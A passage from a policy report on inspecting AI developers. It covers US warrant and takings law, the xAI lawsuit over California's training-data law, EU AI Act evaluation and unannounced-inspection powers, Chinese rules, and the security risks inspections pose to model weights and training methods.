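The second Trump administration has gone back to protecting American companies' technology abroad, this time through bilateral deals. Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* reports that the agreement, signed in October 2025, bars Malaysia from compelling American companies to transfer proprietary knowledge. MITI, Malaysia's trade ministry, describes this as a ban on making them surrender technology to operate in the country. An inspector who reads code on the company's own machine and leaves without a copy has arguably not made the company surrender anything, but a cautious government may prefer not to test that argument.

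That caution would be reasonable, given how the United States can enforce these deals. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, counts ten binding deals, each of which takes effect only when both countries have completed their domestic procedures. Most let a government that suspects a breach take action under its own law, after consultations if practicable. The agreement with Bangladesh expressly lets the United States bring back tariffs. A small country would have to weigh that threat before inspecting an American AI company, even if it had a good legal argument.

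The North American trade agreement is also under review. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, published by the trade association ICPA, lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible changes. The association had found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in published government texts.

### Do surprise inspections need a warrant?

In 1975 an inspector from the American workplace safety agency asked to search the private areas of Bill Barlow's plumbing and electrical business in Idaho, but had no warrant. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency needed one if the owner refused entry, because the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes.

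Inspectors who need a warrant can still arrive unannounced, because they can ask a judge for one without telling the business. They don't have to suspect the business of anything if they can show that they chose it under a neutral plan, such as one based on the number of workers in each industry and how often the agency intends to visit. A lottery among large data centres would probably count as a neutral plan.

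Inspectors of some "closely regulated" industries don't need a warrant. In New York v. Burger (1987), police entered a Brooklyn yard that dismantled cars and found stolen vehicles. The Supreme Court approved the search because the state had a strong interest in preventing car theft, surprise was necessary, and the law told owners to expect inspections and limited their time, place and scope. A law that let inspectors open any file in a developer's repository at any hour would have trouble meeting that last condition.

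Los Angeles v. Patel (2015) made it harder to add industries to the list of closely regulated ones. A city ordinance had required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The Court struck it down by five votes to four because owners had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. It counted only four industries it had ever treated as closely regulated: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car dismantling. It held that hotels did not qualify, even though they needed licences and had to follow many rules.

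AI developers, which face fewer rules than hotels, would probably get the same treatment today. If Congress began to license large training runs, the government could argue that AI is as dangerous as mining, but should not count on winning. Congress could write the law so that inspectors need a warrant whenever a developer refuses them entry.

In Patel, the Court also accepted that police who suspected a hotelier of tampering with the register could guard it until a hearing on the hotelier's objection. A regulator could similarly order an AI developer to preserve its logs, with a hearing before anyone read them.

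A treaty can't override these rights, so they would also apply to international inspectors on American soil. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required a warrant for any inspection that a company refused. An administrative warrant is enough for routine visits, but a challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant, which requires evidence that a violation is probable. If the Senate attached the same condition to MIRI's treaty, the government would have 24 hours to convince a judge, possibly with information from a spy or another country's intelligence service.

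### When must the government pay for a secret?

Under the Fifth Amendment, the American government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property. Pesticide companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their test data, and the agency wanted to use it to assess competitors' products.

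The result depended on what the law had promised when a company submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978, the statute guaranteed secrecy for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so using that data for competitors could be a taking. Companies had no claim for data they submitted before 1972, when the law made no such promise, or after 1978, when they submitted it knowing that the agency might use it.

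Publishing trade secrets can expose the government to a bigger claim. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to reveal their ingredients to the state, which could then publish them. A federal appeals court struck the law down in Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002). According to Musser, this is the only time a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. One thought that publication destroyed the property completely. The other applied a more general test that weighs the loss of value, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

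A confidential inspection takes much less from a company. If inspectors read its code, find no violation and keep what they saw confidential, its competitors learn nothing and the secret keeps its value. An American company might have a better claim under the version of MIRI's treaty that gives Beijing everything the inspectors collect, because its own government would have agreed to show its secrets to a competitor's government. No court has decided a case like that.

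Physical access can be a taking too. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California took farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court distinguished this from ordinary health and safety inspections, which the government may require in return for a permit. A law that forced a developer to give desks to private auditors would be easier to defend as a condition of a licence to train large models.

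Musser suggests that lawmakers avoid promising secrecy, so that companies have weaker claims if the government later publishes what they submitted. This makes sense for laws meant to inform the public, but an inspectorate needs companies' cooperation, and they are less likely to open their files without a promise of secrecy. A better option for inspections is another of Musser's suggestions, arbitration to decide how much a leaked secret was worth. The Supreme Court accepted such a system for pesticides, and Musser thinks having one makes it unlikely that a court would strike down the whole law.

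### xAI's suit against California

A lawsuit over California's AB 2013 has tested these arguments on AI. Since January 2026 the law has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data covering at least 12 topics, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, claiming that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak and was too vague.

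On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. But xAI had described AI companies in general, without claiming that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its compelled speech claim, which was not enough to block the law.

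xAI's competitors have also weakened its case. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. If California accepts those, xAI will have to explain why a similar summary would cost it more. The advocacy group behind CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) objects that xAI is claiming secrecy for material it got from other people. That is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but a company can have a trade secret in a collection of other people's documents.

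xAI appealed, and the judges who heard the case on 18 November 2026 seemed sceptical, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They mentioned recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The climate decision, which the same court had issued nine days earlier, was actually mixed. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that companies must report emissions from their own operations, but that the court blocked rules on emissions in their supply chains and on climate-related financial risk. AB 2013 asks a developer for facts about its own product, which looks more like the part that survived. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

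Even a victory for xAI would have a limited effect on inspections. xAI is challenging a duty to disclose information publicly, and much of its argument would not apply to a regulator that read the data in confidence. Sokhansanj points out that another Californian law, SB 53, avoids much of the problem by letting developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. If xAI wins, lawmakers may find confidential inspection easier to defend in court than mandatory publication.

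### Whom can a company sue after a leak?

A company can usually sue its own government. The EU must compensate for any damage its staff cause in the course of their duties, and an American company can seek compensation for a taking of its property. But treaties usually give international inspectors immunity from lawsuits, so that a hostile government can't use its courts to obstruct them.

Chemical weapons inspectors have much the same immunity as diplomats. The head of the OPCW must discipline staff who break confidentiality and can waive their immunity in serious cases. Under the treaty, the OPCW itself is not liable for its staff's breaches. A special commission can consider confidentiality disputes between the OPCW and a member state, but companies cannot bring cases to it.

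American courts have become slightly more open to claims against international organisations. In Jam v. International Finance Corporation (2019), the Supreme Court decided that the general statute on their immunity gives them no more protection than foreign governments have, and people can sue foreign governments over commercial activities. But a treaty inspection would be hard to describe as commercial, and the treaty could grant wider immunity.

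The company could instead sue a rival that used the secret. American law can apply to foreign companies if some of the wrongdoing happened in the United States. But the company would need to show how its rival got the secret, and it couldn't tell from a Chinese laboratory's better model whether the engineers learned a method from an inspector, a former employee or their own experiments.

Congress partly filled this gap for chemical inspections. Under a 1998 law, an American company can sue the US government for harm caused by OPCW inspectors, including the release of confidential business information. The company must still show that the leak came from the inspection, but the defendant can pay and can't claim immunity. An AI treaty could require every member to pass such a law, which would also give governments a financial reason to be careful about which inspectors they admit.

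## Which public authorities can already demand source code or arrive unannounced?

The European Union has the widest powers. It can order the developer of a large AI model to give it access to the model's code and weights by a deadline. Its officials can also enter some AI companies' offices without warning, but these visits are for checking products rather than models. China's regulators can inspect AI services and demand explanations, and American states mostly require companies to publish plans and report accidents.

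The EU's AI Act has different rules for general-purpose AI models and for the AI systems built on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as the language model behind a chatbot, while the chatbot itself is a system. A system counts as high-risk if, for example, employers use it to choose staff or a machine depends on it for safety. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most systems.

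### Requests for code and weights

The AI Office normally starts by asking a model's developer for documents and information under Article 91 of the act. If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate "systemic" risks, meaning dangers from the most capable models that could affect the whole Union. An alert from a panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. Before any evaluation, the Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

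According to the European Commission's *Power to conduct evaluations*, which gives the article as of 27 July 2026, officials may request access through application programming interfaces or other technical means, "including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, as well as the fines for refusing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how far this access can go. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, officials may ask for:

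- the source code and the model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with the model;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The list is not exhaustive, and the developer must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation. This access goes further than the deepest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, which excluded the training code.

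Even so, the regulation would be a poor tool for finding a secret training run. It mentions the infrastructure that hosts a model, but not compute logs or the chips that trained it. Officials could argue that the open-ended list covers logs, but they would have to explain why they needed them to evaluate the model in question. An undeclared model in another data centre would be outside that evaluation.

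The Commission can do the work itself or appoint independent experts. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI company, look at the expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, and check the expert's security arrangements. The developer can object that an expert isn't qualified or independent, but cannot veto the appointment.

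### Which industry objections did the Commission accept?

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026. BSA, a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, sent its objections on 9 April (BSA, 2026) but won very few changes.

| What BSA asked for | What the final regulation provides | Did BSA get it? |
|---|---|---|
| No access to source code | Access to source code | No |
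| No third-party access to weights | Access to weights, including for appointed experts | No |
| Power to "inspect" the system state but not "modify" it | Power to do both, "during interaction with the model" | No |
| No employee-level access | Employee-level access | No |
| No power to have logging switched off | Power to have logging of the Commission's access switched off, but only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation | Partly |
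| Access only to infrastructure that the developer owns or controls | No such limit | No |
| Access limited to what is necessary and proportionate | Access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" | Partly |
| Compulsory talks before any request for access | Optional talks, as in Article 92 | No |
| A right to ask for an oral hearing, and an independent official to oversee procedure | Written observations only | No |

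The final regulation gives companies at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reports that the draft gave them at least 14.

BSA had little chance of removing source code, because Article 92 mentions it and the Commission can't repeal part of an act through an implementing regulation. BSA also claimed, much as Google had in 2021, that reading the code would add nothing of value. Neither claim holds for rules about how developers train their models.

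BSA objected to the word "modify" because officials might alter a model that customers were using. But evaluators have a good reason to change a model's internal calculations, since doing so can show what causes a behaviour. The final wording suggests that they would make these changes in their own sessions with the model, though it doesn't clearly rule out wider changes.

On weights, BSA pointed out that the EU's code of practice lets outside evaluators work through an interface, on the developer's premises or on secure hardware. It also feared that governments with weaker security would demand access to weights too. The regulation doesn't specify where the weights would be during an evaluation. "Access to model weights" covers both running the model on the developer's machines and receiving a copy. The Commission has to specify the conditions of access in each decision, so the location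 of the weights would depend largely on those conditions.

BSA's best objection is that a developer that can't record what officials looked at will struggle to prove later that a leak came from them. But a developer that can record every question may learn what the officials are testing and adjust the model's answers. BSA suggested a logging method that both sides agree on. The two sides could, for example, keep the record under joint seal, as nuclear inspectors do with their photographs of enrichment halls, and open it only in a dispute.

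### Can officials surprise a model developer?

The European Commission's powers over AI models don't allow surprise visits, and nothing in Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets officials enter a developer's premises. The Commission has to adopt a decision that sets a deadline, which the developer can ask to extend.

However, the regulation sets no minimum time limit for access, so the Commission could in principle demand it within a day, which would be close to an unscheduled data request. But the Commission must consider the company's interests when it sets a deadline, and a developer would probably need more than a day to set up secure access to its code.

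In July 2026 the EU also gave its AI Office the power to make unannounced inspections, through a package of amendments to the AI Act called the Digital Omnibus. The new Article 75a grants this power for the AI systems described here. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the Office became the only supervisor of most AI systems that companies build on their own models, and it also supervises AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the start of these powers to 2 August 2026.

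During an inspection, officials may enter the company's business premises, examine and copy records in any form, question staff, and seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires. They must tell the national authority beforehand, but they don't have to tell the company what they are investigating until they carry out the inspection. If the company resists, the national authority must help the officials, with the police if necessary.

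In countries that require a judge's permission to search business premises, the AI Office has to apply for it. The judge checks that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's file. The Office can apply in advance, so the inspection can still be unannounced.

The AI Office could therefore arrive unannounced at a company that develops models, as long as it was investigating the company's chatbot or another of its products. It probably couldn't use such a visit to search for evidence about the models, because the Omnibus's explanatory notes bar it from using a general power to get round the limits on a related specified one. If officials came across such evidence by accident, though, they could apparently use it against the developer. They may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act,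 but the act also contains the rules for models.

Officials may enter only premises in the EU. If an American developer keeps its engineers and data centres at home, officials might have little more than a sales office in Dublin to search, whereas they could search far more of Mistral, which is based in Paris. The AI Office can also inspect remotely, though it isn't clear how it would force a company to give access to servers in another country.

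The Office would rely mainly on financial penalties to enforce an inspection. It can impose a penalty of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover for each day that the company refuses. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion a year, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or €82 million for 30 days, which a developer with a valuable secret to hide might prefer to pay.

The Office can also order a company to keep any data and documents that it needs to judge compliance, which could include logs.

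### Surprise visits and source code for high-risk systems

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products such as toys and machines are safe, enforce most of the rules on high-risk AI. Article 14 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires member states to give them the power to inspect without notice, enter business premises, buy products under a false identity and take products apart to see how they work. Member states may require a court's approval for some of these powers.

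The same regulation normally gives a company at least 10 working days to comment before an authority takes a measure against it. This rule presumably covers measures such as taking a product off the market but not the decision to inspect, because advance notice would make the power to inspect unannounced almost useless.

Article 74 of the AI Act applies these powers to AI systems and lets authorities inspect remotely. The European Commission's *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market* shows that authorities can get a developer's data much more easily than its code. Where their work requires it, they have full access to the documentation and to the data that the developer used to train and test a high-risk system. To see the source code, they must make a reasoned request, need the code to check the system against the act's requirements, and have exhausted other tests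 and checks or found them insufficient.

Suppose an authority suspects that a program for sorting job applications rejects women. It could arrive at the developer's office without warning and copy the documentation. It would then examine the training data and run test applications through the program. If those checks didn't answer the question, it could ask for the code, perhaps months after the visit. By then the developer would have had time to change the code, and the authority might not be able to tell unless it had kept a fingerprint of the original.

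Authorities have little use yet for their power to demand source code, because they may read the code only to check the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those requirements won't apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Authorities can already use unannounced inspections to enforce other rules, such as the act's bans on certain uses of AI.

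### Who else might see the secrets?

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the act to protect confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The experts who evaluate models have similar duties.

Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if a confidentiality agreement with them protects it. An international inspectorate could build on this clause, but developers might wonder which countries will get such agreements.

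A company's secrets may also reach people working for its competitors. If the European Commission accuses a developer of breaking the rules for models, the developer has a right to see the evidence. The Commission's regulation lets a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts read the full file without redactions, including other companies' documents. They can't be employees of the accused developer or share what they read with it. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases if disclosure would do too much harm. An engineer who reads a rival's code as an outside expert can't forget it, and the regulation partly addresses this problem. Experts who join the accused developer or another company in the same market within three years must report it and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

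### Has the EU used these powers?

As far as the public record shows, the Commission has used only its power to ask questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that the Commission had begun requiring leading developers to explain their security, safety and copyright practices, a few weeks after several AI laboratories had serious cybersecurity incidents.

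The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. It reports that one set of questions, about safety, security and outside evaluations, went to some of the most advanced developers, and another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

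The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq reports that a model developer can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for not answering or for misleading the Office. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 per cent would be €600 million.

By October the Commission was reviewing the replies, and it had written to Chinese companies, among others, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and a request doesn't mean it has found a violation. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, and has been in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

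As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an evaluation under Article 92 or an unannounced inspection under Article 75a. Enforcement began only in August, so this is little evidence of whether the Commission would be willing to use these powers. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may give it a reason to look more closely.

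### The United States

American states rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law provides for inspectors to read a developer's source code.

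Two Californian bills would have relied on private assessors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries, and so a reason to let assessors in. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence, but it would not have required developers to hire them. Under either bill, how much an assessor saw and when would have depended largely on the developer's agreement.

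Federal agencies can use general powers that don't mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can order a company to hand over documents. It sent OpenAI a long list of such demands in 2023. A company has time to reply and can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and gives inspectors no legal right to enter.

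### China

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let the Cyberspace Administration and other departments inspect services offered to the public. Article 19 requires a company to explain where its training data came from, how much it used, how people labelled it and how its algorithms work, and to give inspectors the technical and data support they need. The article doesn't require advance notice or mention source code, though "technical support" could easily include it. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

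Chinese officials have visited AI companies at their offices. In July 2024 an employee of a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that a team from the regulator had come to its office and carried out an audit in a conference room. The officials were testing whether the model's answers were politically acceptable. They could do this by asking it questions, so the visit doesn't show that they read source code.

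China's police have wider rights of entry. Ministry of Public Security rules from 2018 let officers enter the offices and machine rooms of internet companies, including data centres, to check their cybersecurity and copy relevant information. Officers must give advance notice of the time and scope of remote inspections, but not of visits. These inspections check for security failures and don't assess whether an AI model is dangerous.

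The 2023 rules don't cover models that companies develop but don't offer to the Chinese public, so a regulator would need another legal basis to check a secret research model. The Chinese government could probably find one, but other governments would still have to rely on its account of what the inspectors saw.

### How the powers compare

| Authority | Who inspects | Notice | How deeply |
|---|---|---|---|
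| EU AI Office, for models | Its staff or independent experts | A deadline, with no fixed minimum | Code, weights, hosting infrastructure and employee-level access |
| EU AI Office, for companies' own AI products | Its staff, with police help if necessary | None required | EU premises, records and staff |
| EU national authorities, for high-risk systems | National officials | None required for visits; a reasoned request for code | Full data sets; code as a last resort |
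| California and New York | No routine inspectors; companies report to state offices | Not applicable | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Its staff | A deadline for documents | Documents relevant to an investigation |
| China's Cyberspace Administration and other departments | Government officials | None required by the 2023 rules | Explanations of data and algorithms, plus technical support |

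## How much damage could an inspection do?

The worst thing an inspection could do to a developer is let someone copy its model weights, because that person would then have the model permanently. Inspectors seldom need a copy, so a leak of training methods is more likely. An inspector can leak a method from memory, but rivals often discover the same method independently within months or years. How much either loss should count against inspections depends partly on what foreign governments can already steal.

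| Harm | What would get out | How long it stays valuable | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The whole model | Until rivals catch up commercially; longer if the model helps with attacks | No |
| Leak of methods | Ways to train better or cheaper models | Weeks to years | No, but the loss shrinks as rivals make the same discoveries |
| Spying by a rival's inspectors | Military uses of chips, unrepaired software flaws, names of key staff | Until someone repairs the flaws; years for the rest | Only the flaws |
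| A new way in for attackers | Whatever the inspectors' accounts can reach | Depends on what the attackers take | The company can close the accounts but can't recover the data |
| Exposure of training data | Users' conversations, licensed books and recordings | A lifetime for personal secrets | No, though money can compensate publishers |
| Disruption | Nothing leaks, but staff and chips lose time | Not applicable | Mostly |
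| Demands from other governments | Code, safeguards and users' data | Years | With difficulty, once one government has access |

### Weights and methods

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied the security of model weights for RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the study. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and one at level 5 might stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

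Leading developers are well below level 5. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. The ratings come from two unnamed people, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting weights, made a similar estimate for most leading developers.

Thieves could use stolen weights immediately. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that they could also strip out the model's safeguards and distribute the altered model. The developer's commercial loss would shrink as rivals caught up. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, puts Chinese models about half a year behind American ones, and Mahmood, testifying to Congress the same month, said seven months. A model that helps people attack computer networks could remain dangerous for much longer.

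Model weights at least take up a lot of space. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte and would take more than 11 days to send over a connection limited to one megabyte a second. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft set of rules for security level 5, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want developers to build limits like this on connection speed into the hardware. An inspector can test a model on the developer's machines without taking a copy.

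Methods are much harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended the RAND work to methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Some methods fill tens of thousands of lines of code, but others can be explained in a few sentences. Experts at their workshop pointed out that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method. A rival that has all three can apply it to every model it trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model.

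Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to train an equally good model. At that rate, a company that acquired seven months' worth of better methods could train an equally good model with about 47 per cent less computation. Acquiring the methods behind a seven-month lead in models may save less, because some of that lead may come from having more chips.

Methods already move between companies when staff change jobs. The 20 experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs could get secrets from former employees. This is opinion rather than a count of thefts, but it suggests that the harm from an inspection depends on how many people already know a method. Six inspectors would increase that number by about 1 per cent if 500 employees knew the method, and by 60 per cent if only ten did.

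Code can also leak without an inspector. Some of Anthropic's code leaked in spring 2026, and Lohn says it included a routine for poisoning models built to copy Anthropic's. Rivals then knew what to avoid, but a company can rewrite such a routine.

### What could a rival government's inspectors collect?

Inspectors from a competing state might work for its intelligence services. Daley (2026) points out in the War on the Rocks essay *Proving the Negative* that even checking the size of a training run could show a rival how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. This information would probably stay valuable longer than knowledge of a training method, since a country can't quickly move or rebuild its data centres.

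A developer's internal messages might be more damaging than its code. Lohn says that companies such as Anthropic have a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws. An inspector who saw the list could help their government break into organisations that hadn't yet fixed them. Some take a long time to do so because they can't easily shut down their systems.

ProtoThema also reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency called AI companies' undisclosed discoveries a significant threat to encryption, although American authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A foreign inspector who read about such a discovery might help their government decipher messages it had intercepted years earlier.

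Inspectors who could question employees at their desks, as Whole-Lab Inspection allows, would also soon learn which ones were worth recruiting. According to Lohn, the Chinese government has both tempted and coerced AI researchers into moving to China. Inspectors who saw only chip records would not learn whom to approach.

### A new way in for attackers

According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #192*, security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff messaging system, in autumn 2026 by exploiting flaws in third-party software. An inspectorate with a login to a developer's systems would be another third party with flaws of its own. If it had logins to several developers' systems, one break-in at the inspectorate could expose them all.

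Inspectors who can see everything also weaken one of a developer's main defences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want developers to divide their secrets into compartments, so that one spy can't collect them all. At the highest level they describe, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, but a Whole-Lab inspector would have access to every one. The AI agents that would help inspectors read the records pose a similar problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that even a company's own AI tools may show employees information from compartments they aren't allowed to enter.

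Surprise makes these risks harder to manage. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, people who enter the most sensitive areas without an escort would need the highest clearance, which involves interviews with them and their referees. No program could run on the machines that hold the weights until the developer had tested and approved it. A developer couldn't complete these checks in 24 hours. The inspectorate could vet a pool of inspectors in advance and the developer could escort them, but inspectors who brought their own software might have to wait several days to use it. A rule that staff must admit inspectors at an hour's notice would also make it easier for impostors to get in.

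### Personal data and lost time

Lohn describes people who record everything they tell AI tools, including things they might once have told only a therapist or a spouse, and warns that a thief could use the records to coerce them. Developers that train on users' conversations may hold similar material. Unlike a leaked password, a leaked medical history can't be changed. A leak of licensed material, such as a publisher's archive, would be less serious because the developer could compensate the publisher. Inspectors checking the size of a training run have no reason to open either kind of data.

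Lost time is the easiest harm to repair. If all 20 of the challenge inspections that MIRI's draft treaty allows in a country each year were at the same data centre, and each stopped work there for a day, the data centre would be idle for about 5.5 per cent of the year. A company racing to release a model might still resent losing a day.

Inspections could take up more of a developer's time if they led it to tighten its security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' highest security level bans remote work on secret methods, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site. Their experts agreed that strict measures are expensive but disagreed about whether they are worth it. A developer that expected foreign inspectors might adopt some of these measures to keep the inspectors from seeing its secrets.

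### Would other governments want the same access?

If the United States let Chinese inspectors read code in California, other governments might ask for the same access as a condition of doing business in their countries. A government that jails its critics could use a chatbot's records to find more of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) favours international checks but warns that they could centralise information and power. It proposes checking only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The chip threshold would spare small companies, but popular chatbots also run on thousands of chips, so they could still be inspected.

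Governments can make these demands without a treaty, and China's regulators can already ask companies that serve the Chinese public about their training data. A treaty could help developers resist such demands if it named the only inspectors entitled to see their code. However, a developer that had already accepted some foreign access would find it difficult to argue that such access is too dangerous.

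### Can governments already steal these secrets?

AI Frontiers replies to most of these objections by arguing that foreign governments can already steal AI companies' secrets, so admitting their inspectors would change little. Employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on Slack. Governments can bribe or coerce insiders, hack networks or plant spyware in equipment before it reaches the company. If one country raced ahead, its methods would therefore soon leak to its rival.

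There is good evidence that theft is possible. Security at level 3 isn't designed to stop a capable state. In January 2026 an American court convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets, according to Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question*. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI infrastructure for companies linked to the Chinese state.

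But there is less evidence that governments have already stolen most of what inspectors would see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of weights by December 2025, although a successful thief would be unlikely to announce it. Chinese developers have also worked hard to copy American models from outside. Just Security describes campaigns, disclosed in February 2026, that used fraudulent accounts to collect a model's answers and train another model on them. Toner (2026) explained in Senate testimony that this copying relies on access that developers sell to customers. A company that already had the weights would have little need to copy a model this way. Chinese intelligence agencies might have weights that they don't share with Chinese companies, but in that case the theft has done less commercial damage.

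China's lag behind American models doesn't settle the question. Chinese developers might know every American method and still lag because they have fewer chips.

Theft is also slow, expensive and uncertain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency as roughly 100 people working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million. The most capable countries can run more than 100 of these a year, but AI companies are not their only targets. Whole-Lab inspectors, by contrast, would have permission to read everything every day.

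AI Frontiers' reply is weaker for developers with better security, because they have more to lose by letting inspectors in. If developers reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, as Thiergart and colleagues hope, the reply will be least convincing just when models are likely to be more dangerous. It also doesn't apply to the many countries that can't run such operations but whose nationals might work for an international inspectorate.

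The United States and China would also have different things to lose. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, China has embraced models whose weights anyone can download. Nobody needs to steal those weights, but the leading American developers keep theirs private. American inspectors in China could still learn about unreleased models, training data and chips. NIPP, an American think tank, argues that China gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. That is a good reason to reject an unverified agreement, but inspectors would check whether China was speeding up.

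The reply is strongest for methods that hundreds of people at a poorly protected company know. It doesn't justify giving a rival government lists of software flaws or access to closely guarded weights.

#### Would hidden projects still come to light?

AI Frontiers also claims that a government would struggle to hide a large AI project. The two claims are compatible, since the essay relies mainly on counting chips to find hidden projects, not on stealing secrets. But leaks would make the chip count less effective, because a government could use methods its inspectors had learned abroad to run a secret project at home. Seven months of improvements in methods would cut the chips needed for a training run of the same length from 10,000 to about 5,300. A government that started from stolen weights could skip most of the training. Lohn reports that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of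 dollars' worth of American chips, so the count may already have gaps.

The essay's examples of how secrets leak are also about companies. A secret government laboratory wouldn't let its staff publish their research or leave for a competitor, so the ease of stealing from OpenAI is poor evidence that American spies would find a military project in China.

### Does better checking always expose more?

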